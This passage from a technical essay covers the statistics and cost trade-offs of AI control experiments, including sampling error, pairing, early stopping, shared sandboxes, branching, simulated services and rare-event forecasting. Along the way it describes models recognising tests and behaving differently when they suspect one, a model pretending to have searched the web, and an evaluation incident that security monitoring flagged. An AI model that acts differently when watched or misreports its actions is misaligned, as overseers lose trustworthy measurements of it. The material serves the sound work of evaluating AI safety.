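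The overall rate also combines models with very different rates. The counts imply that nine of the ten runs with a recorded incident involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had 43 runs, and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35. The other five models had 44 runs and no recorded incident. If the runs are treated as independent, the intervals are 11–35% for Mythos 5 and 0.5–14.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the upper bound for the other five together is 6.6%. With a different mix of models, the same evaluation could easily have produced an overall rate of 3% or 15%.

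This batch was also not a random sample. UK AISI examined the runs closely because its security monitoring had raised an alarm, and batches flagged this way will tend to have higher rates than others. The institute is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour, which should better show how often it occurs.

### Sampling error and realism

A confidence interval covers only the chance involved in sampling runs and tasks, so its width depends on what the experimenter wants to generalise to. For the 20 web shop tasks with eight runs each, a measured rate of 10% and *ρ* = 0.3, the uncertainty is ±3.9 points if the result is meant to describe only those tasks, because differences between tasks are then not a source of error. If it is meant to describe other tasks of the same kind in the same shop, the uncertainty is ±8.2 points, and unlimited repetition of the 20 tasks would only reduce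 it to ±7.2. These wider intervals assume that the 20 tasks are a random sample, but researchers tend to choose tasks they can build and score. The experiment provides no interval for a real company's systems.

Infrastructure adds systematic errors to the sampling error. Anthropic advises scepticism about differences of less than three points between published agent scores unless the testers document their resource settings and use the same ones. A control experiment with 1,280 independent runs could therefore have a larger total error than its interval of ±1.6 points suggests.

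If a test is unrealistic, its estimate may be too high or too low. According to UK AISI, the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms, so the results do not show whether the model could succeed against a well-defended system. In the evaluation that led to the incident report, the agents had open internet access and the developers' misuse filters were off. UK AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts. Observing the same rate in 122,000 independent runs would narrow the interval to 8.0–8.4%, but it would not help answer that question.

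A second environment for the web shop experiment might cost another $30,000, which would pay for about 1,900 more runs in the first. If the 1,280 runs already cover most of the shop's tasks, the second environment is probably the better use of the money. Two environments are too few to give a reliable confidence interval for the rate across systems in general, but a rate of 2% in one and 20% in the other would show that neither can be assumed to hold in deployment.

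## Cheaper designs and what they give up

At $15.60 per run, few budgets cover 430 runs per condition, let alone a second environment. Experimenters can either get more information from each run or make runs cheaper. Pairing and sequential stopping get more information from each run without changing the environment. The other designs make runs cheaper by replacing part of the realistic work with a substitute, so their results depend on how well the substitute matches the original.

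### Pairing conditions

In a paired experiment, every condition gets the same tasks and starts with the same images, orders in the database and simulated date. The experimenter then compares the conditions task by task. Some tasks lead to unsafe actions more often than others, but this difference appears in every condition and largely cancels out.

With 20 web shop tasks per condition, eight runs per task, an unsafe rate of about 10% and an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the uncertainty in the difference between two conditions' rates is ±11.6 percentage points if they use different sets of tasks. With the same number of runs, it falls to ±5.5 points if both conditions use the same tasks and the safeguards change every task's rate by about the same amount.

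If each task is run once under each set of safeguards, only the tasks that end differently under the two sets provide evidence about which set is safer. Suppose that, out of 160 tasks, 14 end unsafely only under the first set, 4 only under the second, and 6 under both. If the sets were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3% of the time. An analysis that ignores the pairing compares 20 unsafe episodes with 10, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

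Pairing helps less if a safeguard works on only some tasks, because the differences between tasks then no longer cancel. A crash in one condition also leaves the matching episode in the other unpaired. Pairing makes the comparison between conditions more precise, but not the estimate of each condition's own rate.

### Stopping early

A clear result may emerge long before the last planned episode, but testing for one repeatedly raises the risk of a false positive. If there is no real difference, an experimenter who tests five times as the data come in, each time at the usual 5% threshold, will still find one about 14% of the time. Sequential designs use stricter thresholds to keep the overall false positive rate at 5%. With five tests, for example, the Pocock boundary requires a difference of 2.41 standard errors each time instead of 1.96.

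The sequential probability ratio test lets the experimenter check the results after every episode. Suppose the experimenter is testing whether the web shop's unsafe rate is 5% or 10%. An unsafe episode is twice as likely at the higher rate, so it adds ln 2, or 0.69, to a running score. A safe episode is slightly less likely at the higher rate (90% against 95%), so it subtracts 0.054. The experimenter concludes that the rate is 10% if the score reaches 1.56, and 5% if it falls to −2.77.

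These boundaries allow a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the lower rate and a 20% chance of wrongly accepting the higher one. If the first 52 episodes are all safe, the experiment ends there, and each unsafe episode delays the end by about 14 episodes. On average, the test takes about 114 episodes if the true rate is 5% and 65 if it is 10%. A fixed design with the same error rates takes about 183, so stopping early saves $1,100 to $1,800 on average at the web shop's price.

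The calculation assumes independent episodes whose results arrive one at a time. With 50 shops running in parallel, 49 episodes may still be under way when the score crosses a boundary, and the experimenter has already paid for much of their work. Short episodes also finish first. If long episodes are unsafe more often, the early results will look too reassuring unless the experimenter adds results to the score in the order the episodes started.

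Early stopping also distorts the measured rate, because an experiment that ends because of a cluster of unsafe episodes tends to overstate how common they are. It doesn't shorten an experiment with no unsafe episodes, since bounding the rate at 1% still takes 299 safe runs.

### Two-stage sampling

Most tasks have a version that takes less engineering work. Instead of running the whole web shop, the experimenter could give the agent only the source file with the discount fault and a few tests. In two-stage sampling, the agent attempts *N* tasks in this simple setting, and the experimenter picks *n* of them at random to run in the realistic setting as well. The *n* matched pairs show how results in the two settings relate, and the remaining simple runs show whether those *n* tasks were typical.

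Suppose 12% of the realistic runs are unsafe. In the simple setting, the rate is 8% on the matched tasks but 6% on all tasks, so the randomly chosen tasks were riskier than average, and the experimenter corrects the realistic rate downwards. If a difference of one percentage point in the simple setting corresponds to 0.9 points in the realistic one in the matched pairs, the estimate becomes 12 + 0.9 × (6 − 8) = 10.2%.

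The saving depends on the correlation *r* between the simple and the realistic result on the same task. A share *r*² of the realistic variance is predictable from the simple result, and the experimenter averages this part over all *N* tasks. The rest is averaged over only *n*. If *σ*² is the variance of a single realistic result, the variance of the estimate is

*σ*² × [(1 − *r*²)/*n* + *r*²/*N*]

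The table shows how many ordinary realistic runs would give the same precision as 160 realistic and 3,000 simple ones.

| Correlation *r* | Equivalent realistic runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 160 |
| 0.3 | 175 |
| 0.5 | 210 |
| 0.7 | 298 |
| 0.9 | 686 |

At *r* = 0.7, the simple runs are equivalent to 138 realistic ones, which would cost about $2,150, so the design saves money only if a simple run costs less than 72 cents. If the realistic runs are eight-hour episodes that cost $200 each, that limit rises to $9.20. The first 1,000 simple runs provide most of the benefit. They bring the total to the equivalent of 272 realistic runs, and an unlimited number would bring it only to 314.

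A correlation of 0.7 is optimistic for single runs. If the intraclass correlation is 0.3 in both settings, two runs of the same task correlate at only 0.3 within a setting, and at no more than that across settings. The result would then carry about as much information as 175 runs. Averaging several simple runs of each task raises the maximum correlation to about 0.55, but costs more. The simple setting also needs many different tasks, since 3,000 runs of the same 90 tasks would carry about as much information as 280 independent runs.

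The experimenter usually doesn't know *r* in advance and has to estimate it from the matched pairs. The estimate is rough when few episodes are unsafe, and *r* can't be calculated at all if none of the 160 realistic runs is unsafe.

Reusing the correlation *r* from an earlier model is risky because a new model may behave differently in one of the two settings. Suppose the experimenter corrects the estimate as if *r* were 0.7, but for the new model it is only 0.2. The corrected estimate is then about as precise as one from 133 realistic runs, which is worse than using the 160 realistic runs alone. It is still correct on average, but an interval calculated from the old correlation would be too narrow by a factor of 1.5. Each new model therefore needs its own matched realistic runs.

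### Sharing software between environments

Thirty copies of the web shop load the same database program and web server thirty times, although only the data differ. *CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system that avoids this duplication when training agents to operate websites and desktops. The system, built by a different team from Sandman's, starts the software once and gives each environment a private "state capsule" with its data, files and browser sessions.

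Each agent has a capsule that records only that agent's changes, and all capsules share one read-only copy of the original data. When an agent clicks a button, the system looks up that agent's capsule and directs the server's reads and writes to it. To reset an environment, the system attaches a fresh capsule and leaves the server running.

The team compared this arrangement with ordinary Docker containers on three benchmarks. The table gives the results for WebArena (tasks on self-hosted websites) and OSWorld (desktop tasks), with eight environments running at once. Memory and storage figures are per environment.

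| Measurement | WebArena, containers | WebArena, shared | OSWorld, containers | OSWorld, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 68.9 s | 25.7 s | 20.8 s | 5.8 s |
| Whole batch | 69.2 s | 31.1 s | 27.5 s | 8.9 s |
| Memory | 2,103 MiB | 464 MiB | 2,654 MiB | 837 MiB |
| Added storage | 6,757 MiB | 13 MiB | 63 MiB | 29 MiB |

The paper's headline claims of 6.2 times the throughput and a 9.2-fold reduction in memory come from the third benchmark, VisualWebArena. The detailed measurements in the paper for that benchmark imply factors of only about 4.3 for throughput and 1.7 for memory.

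In a separate test with eight environments, storing only the changes cut storage from 53 to 25 GiB but barely affected memory. Sharing the running software then cut its memory from 13.6 to 3.2 GiB. The agents' browsers together still needed about 7 GiB, so total memory use fell by roughly half.

To check whether the cheaper environments gave the same results, the team ran four models on all three benchmarks with both shared software and containers, keeping prompts, settings and scoring the same. The models scored higher with shared software in all twelve comparisons. Most differences were small, but Muse-Glimmer-30B solved 34.4% of OSWorld tasks with shared software and 24.4% with containers.

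Sharing probably changed the results, although Yan, Jiao and colleagues conclude that it preserves performance. If the two methods were equivalent and the twelve comparisons independent, all twelve would favour the same method only about once in 2,000 experiments. The team counted unresolved environment errors as failures, so sharing may have scored higher simply because the faster system had fewer errors. Even an improvement of this kind is a reason not to mix the two methods in a control experiment, because it could also change the unsafe rate.

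State can leak between environments if the system doesn't track a file or cache that programs can write to, or if a background job is no longer linked to its environment. State can also leak during a reset. In 100 stress tests, switching to a new capsule while requests were still in progress mixed old and new state every time. Waiting for those requests to finish prevented this in all 100. The team says longer runs and more varied changes still need testing.

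Much of the web shop is unsuitable for sharing between episodes, because the agent edits the API and restarts it, which would interrupt every other episode using the same process. Sharing suits tasks in which the agent only uses the software. It would also save little when models are expensive, since the environment accounts for only $0.83 of a $14.83 attempt.

An environment that uses fewer resources can also narrow the range of tasks. When Yuan and colleagues replaced containers with private directories, they cut the storage for SWE-smith from 295 to 13.5 GB, but they kept only the tasks that worked with the default installation commands, about 20,000 of 50,000. The dropped tasks needed additional setup or checks, and may be the ones that most resemble a complicated real system.

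### Branching from the middle of an episode

An experimenter can save the environment and the conversation partway through an episode and continue several times from that point, so the shared beginning runs only once. Each continuation is called a branch, and the agent's random choices make the branches diverge.

*DeltaBox* saves and restores the state of programming tasks in milliseconds. To save a state, it freezes the files changed so far, directs later changes to a new layer, and keeps a frozen copy of the agent's process. Saving takes about 11 milliseconds and happens while the agent is already waiting for its model. Returning to a saved state takes an average of 1.9 milliseconds. The developers started up to 64 branches from one state.

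This speed matters for search programs that return to an earlier state after almost every command, but much less for two-hour episodes. In the same tests, two systems that restore whole virtual machines took 0.4 and 0.6 seconds. They would suit the web shop better, because *DeltaBox* runs all branches in one virtual machine and does not restore files outside the task's code directory. It also cannot undo changes to a remote database, so one branch could find orders that another had placed.

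Branching saves a smaller share of the money than of the time. If the web shop's agent branches after 90 of its 135 calls, each further branch runs only the last third of the calls, but these account for almost half the token cost because the conversation is longest then. Each further branch costs about $7.60 including scoring, roughly half the price of a fresh attempt.

The branches also resemble each other more than fresh runs do. They share the task and everything the agent did before the branch point, including any early mistake that made an unsafe action likely. Suppose the correlation between branches is 0.6, twice the value for separate runs of a task. Eight branches would then cost about $68 and, after adjusting for the design effect, carry as much information as 1.5 independent runs. Four fresh runs of the task would cost the same and carry as much information as about 2.1 independent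 runs, so branching would be the worse choice for estimating an overall rate.

Branches are more useful for studying a particular moment. An experimenter can restore the shop to just before an important decision and continue 20 times under each of two safeguards. This is a strong form of pairing because every run starts from the same state, but the result applies only to that state. The experimenter also has to choose branch points by a rule fixed in advance, because choosing moments that already led to unsafe actions would make unsafe actions look more common than they are.

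### Simulated and recorded services

An experimenter can replace a live service with an imitation that returns fixed replies, plays back recorded ones, or has a language model write plausible ones. In the web shop, the payment provider is a natural candidate, because the agent uses it but has no reason to change it. Fixed and recorded replies are also the same in every episode, which removes some random variation.

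*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank screens customer-service agents this way before live tests. A batch of 100 simulated conversations took less than ten minutes and exposed failed tool calls and a misconfigured server. Nubank imitates every tool that changes something, so the screening does not test delays, stored data or side effects. Engineers also have to update the imitations when the real services change.

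A simulated service can be less accurate than measurements suggest. *AgentOrch* (2026), a test of workflows that models write for connected services, replayed actions recorded with real services in a simulated version. The real and simulated services agreed on 97–99% of measures such as the order of actions and their side effects. But this method tests only recorded actions, and an unsafe action may be one that nobody anticipated. If a model acts unsafely in 1% of episodes, simulation errors in even 2–3% of episodes could outnumber the unsafe episodes.

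*MIRAGE* (2026) proposes two levels for judging a simulated service. The lower level requires replies to have the right status codes and structure. The higher level also requires values that the real service could have returned. A simulated payment provider that always returned a well-formed price of zero would meet only the lower level.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) compared simulated with real results on a much larger scale. A team at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had an unreleased model write the next response. A grading model counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these responses. After the release, the team measured how often each kind occurred in real use. OpenAI describes the expense as a one-time infrastructure cost, after which it can reuse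 the conversations and graders.

Across three releases, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is across kinds of misbehaviour, some far more common than others, so it cannot be used as the *r* of two-stage sampling. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model in only 11 of 20 categories, but in 8 of the 11 where rates really changed.

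The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on conversations from its own deployment, so that only the environment differed from real use. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect that most of the mismatch came from differences in the software that generated the responses, which they have since fixed.

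Tools that depend on outside data are harder to simulate. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the team had a language model simulate the tools' replies. This simulator could consult the original session, run commands in a copy of the code, look up earlier replies and read from live services. Another model then tried to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. A perfect simulation would fool it 50% of the time. The simulator fooled it 49.5% of the time with these aids and 11.6% without them.

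That is encouraging, but the team tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, and the same model served as both simulator and judge. The agent could also still behave differently in the simulator even if the judge notices no differences. In the web shop, a simulator might have to reply to each of 135 commands, and at one cent per reply it would cost more than the real environment.

### Predicting rare events from common ones

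If one episode in 10,000 is unsafe, measuring the rate takes more realistic runs than a team can afford. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to predict such events from near misses. It estimates the probability that each prompt would lead to a bad response, rather than recording whether it did. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the highest ones tend to grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases.

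The method converts each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are. If the points lie roughly on a line, extending the line predicts the highest probability among many more prompts. Suppose one task in 10 has at least a 0.1% chance of an unsafe outcome, and one in 100 has at least a 1% chance. Then −ln *p* falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by a third with each further factor of ten, the riskiest task in 1,000 has a probability of about 4.6%, and the riskiest in 10,000 about 13%.

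In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the probability of a harmful response to the riskiest of up to 90,000 prompts. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 72% of cases, and too low in 34%. They also tested harmful model actions, such as seeking power, but only with multiple-choice questions, and they note that models may act differently from how they answer.

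A later test was less favourable. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real user prompts marked as toxic and predicted the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by a factor of about 60 in an example they picked to show a large error.

They trace such errors to the assumptions that the line stays straight beyond the observed data and that the sample includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst results. If a dangerous kind is too rare to appear in the sample, the line describes only the other kinds. A control setting with one environment is particularly prone to this problem because its sample never includes failures specific to other systems.

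Cost is another obstacle for long episodes. Estimating a 1% probability for one task takes hundreds of runs, and the method needs such estimates for many tasks. It is more practical for a single decision. With a 100,000-token conversation already cached, sampling the agent's next command 500 times would cost about $55 at GPT-6 Astra's prices, compared with $7,800 for 500 full episodes.

Importance sampling makes rare events more frequent, then corrects the estimate for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to make harmful responses more likely, samples from the altered model, and weights each response by how likely the original model was to produce it relative to the altered model. This requires access to the model's internals. The method also works best for short outputs, because the weights multiply over an episode.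 A ratio of 0.9 at each of 135 steps gives a total weight below one in a million, so a few unusual episodes can dominate the estimate.

Multilevel splitting uses branches for the same purpose. Suppose one run in ten reaches a recognisable warning stage, and one in ten of those goes on to an unsafe action. Out of 100 fresh runs, about ten reach the warning stage. Continuing each of those ten times gives 100 branches with about ten unsafe outcomes, compared with about one in the fresh runs alone. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimated 1% chance that a fresh run reaches an unsafe action through the warning stage. The estimate leaves out unsafe actions reached any other way.

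Schwarzer and Niekum add that methods designed to produce many failures may be dangerous if the failures are severe, so these methods also need good isolation.

### Realism or more runs

A cheap substitute may give misleading results because a model can recognise it as a test. Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 by asking a second copy of the model whether a record came from a test or from real use. The copy classified 98.9–100% of records from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Obvious cues included exam-style questions and requests for a file named "solution.py".

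A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the team also searched the models' reasoning for such thoughts. In two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. A grading model also judged that these thoughts had affected the tested model's decisions more often in these tests than in simulated deployments. If an agent behaves better when it suspects a test, any safeguard tested on it will look effective.

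These results are stronger evidence for making tasks realistic than for building live infrastructure. The model recognised the conventional tests as tests, including those that involved programming in real code repositories. The simulated deployments did not run a copy of a company's systems, yet all three measures of awareness stayed within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real use, apparently because the conversations were real. A web shop with six live services might still look like a test if the complaint about a discount code sounded artificial.

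Recognition also matters less when researchers instruct the agent to attempt the side task than when they want to know what it does unprompted.

The case for live services is stronger when failures arise from how the services interact. A simulated queue that accepts every job once cannot reproduce a race between the queue and a restarting API, so additional runs would not reveal the race's effects. An experiment on how agents handle such failures needs real versions of at least the two services involved.

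The opposing argument is that a realistic setting run too few times cannot distinguish the safeguards under study. Both arguments can be right because they concern different measurements. For estimating how often something unsafe happens, rather than comparing safeguards, a fairly small realistic sample can be more accurate than any number of runs in a misleading simple setting. Suppose the true unsafe rate is 10% and a simple setting shows 6%, however often the experimenter runs it. A sample of 56 independent realistic runs, costing about $900, has a typical error of the same four points. If the simple setting were off by only one point, matching it would take 900 realistic runs and about $14,000.

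Fifty-six runs per condition are too few for most comparisons of safeguards, because they can reliably detect an increase from 10% only if the rate reaches about 30%. A simple setting with 1,500 independent runs per condition can distinguish 10% from 7%. Any error the setting introduces may cancel out if it affects both conditions equally, but not if the agent recognises the test and behaves well under both sets of safeguards, since the results would then show no difference between them.

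Researchers can check whether a cheap test at least ranks its subjects correctly. Williams and colleagues did this for successive models, using kinds of forbidden content whose real rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's established test, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, while simulated deployment predicted it 92% of the time. The study compared models in chat conversations, not safeguards, but its results are a reason to validate a cheap setting against some realistic runs before trusting its ranking.
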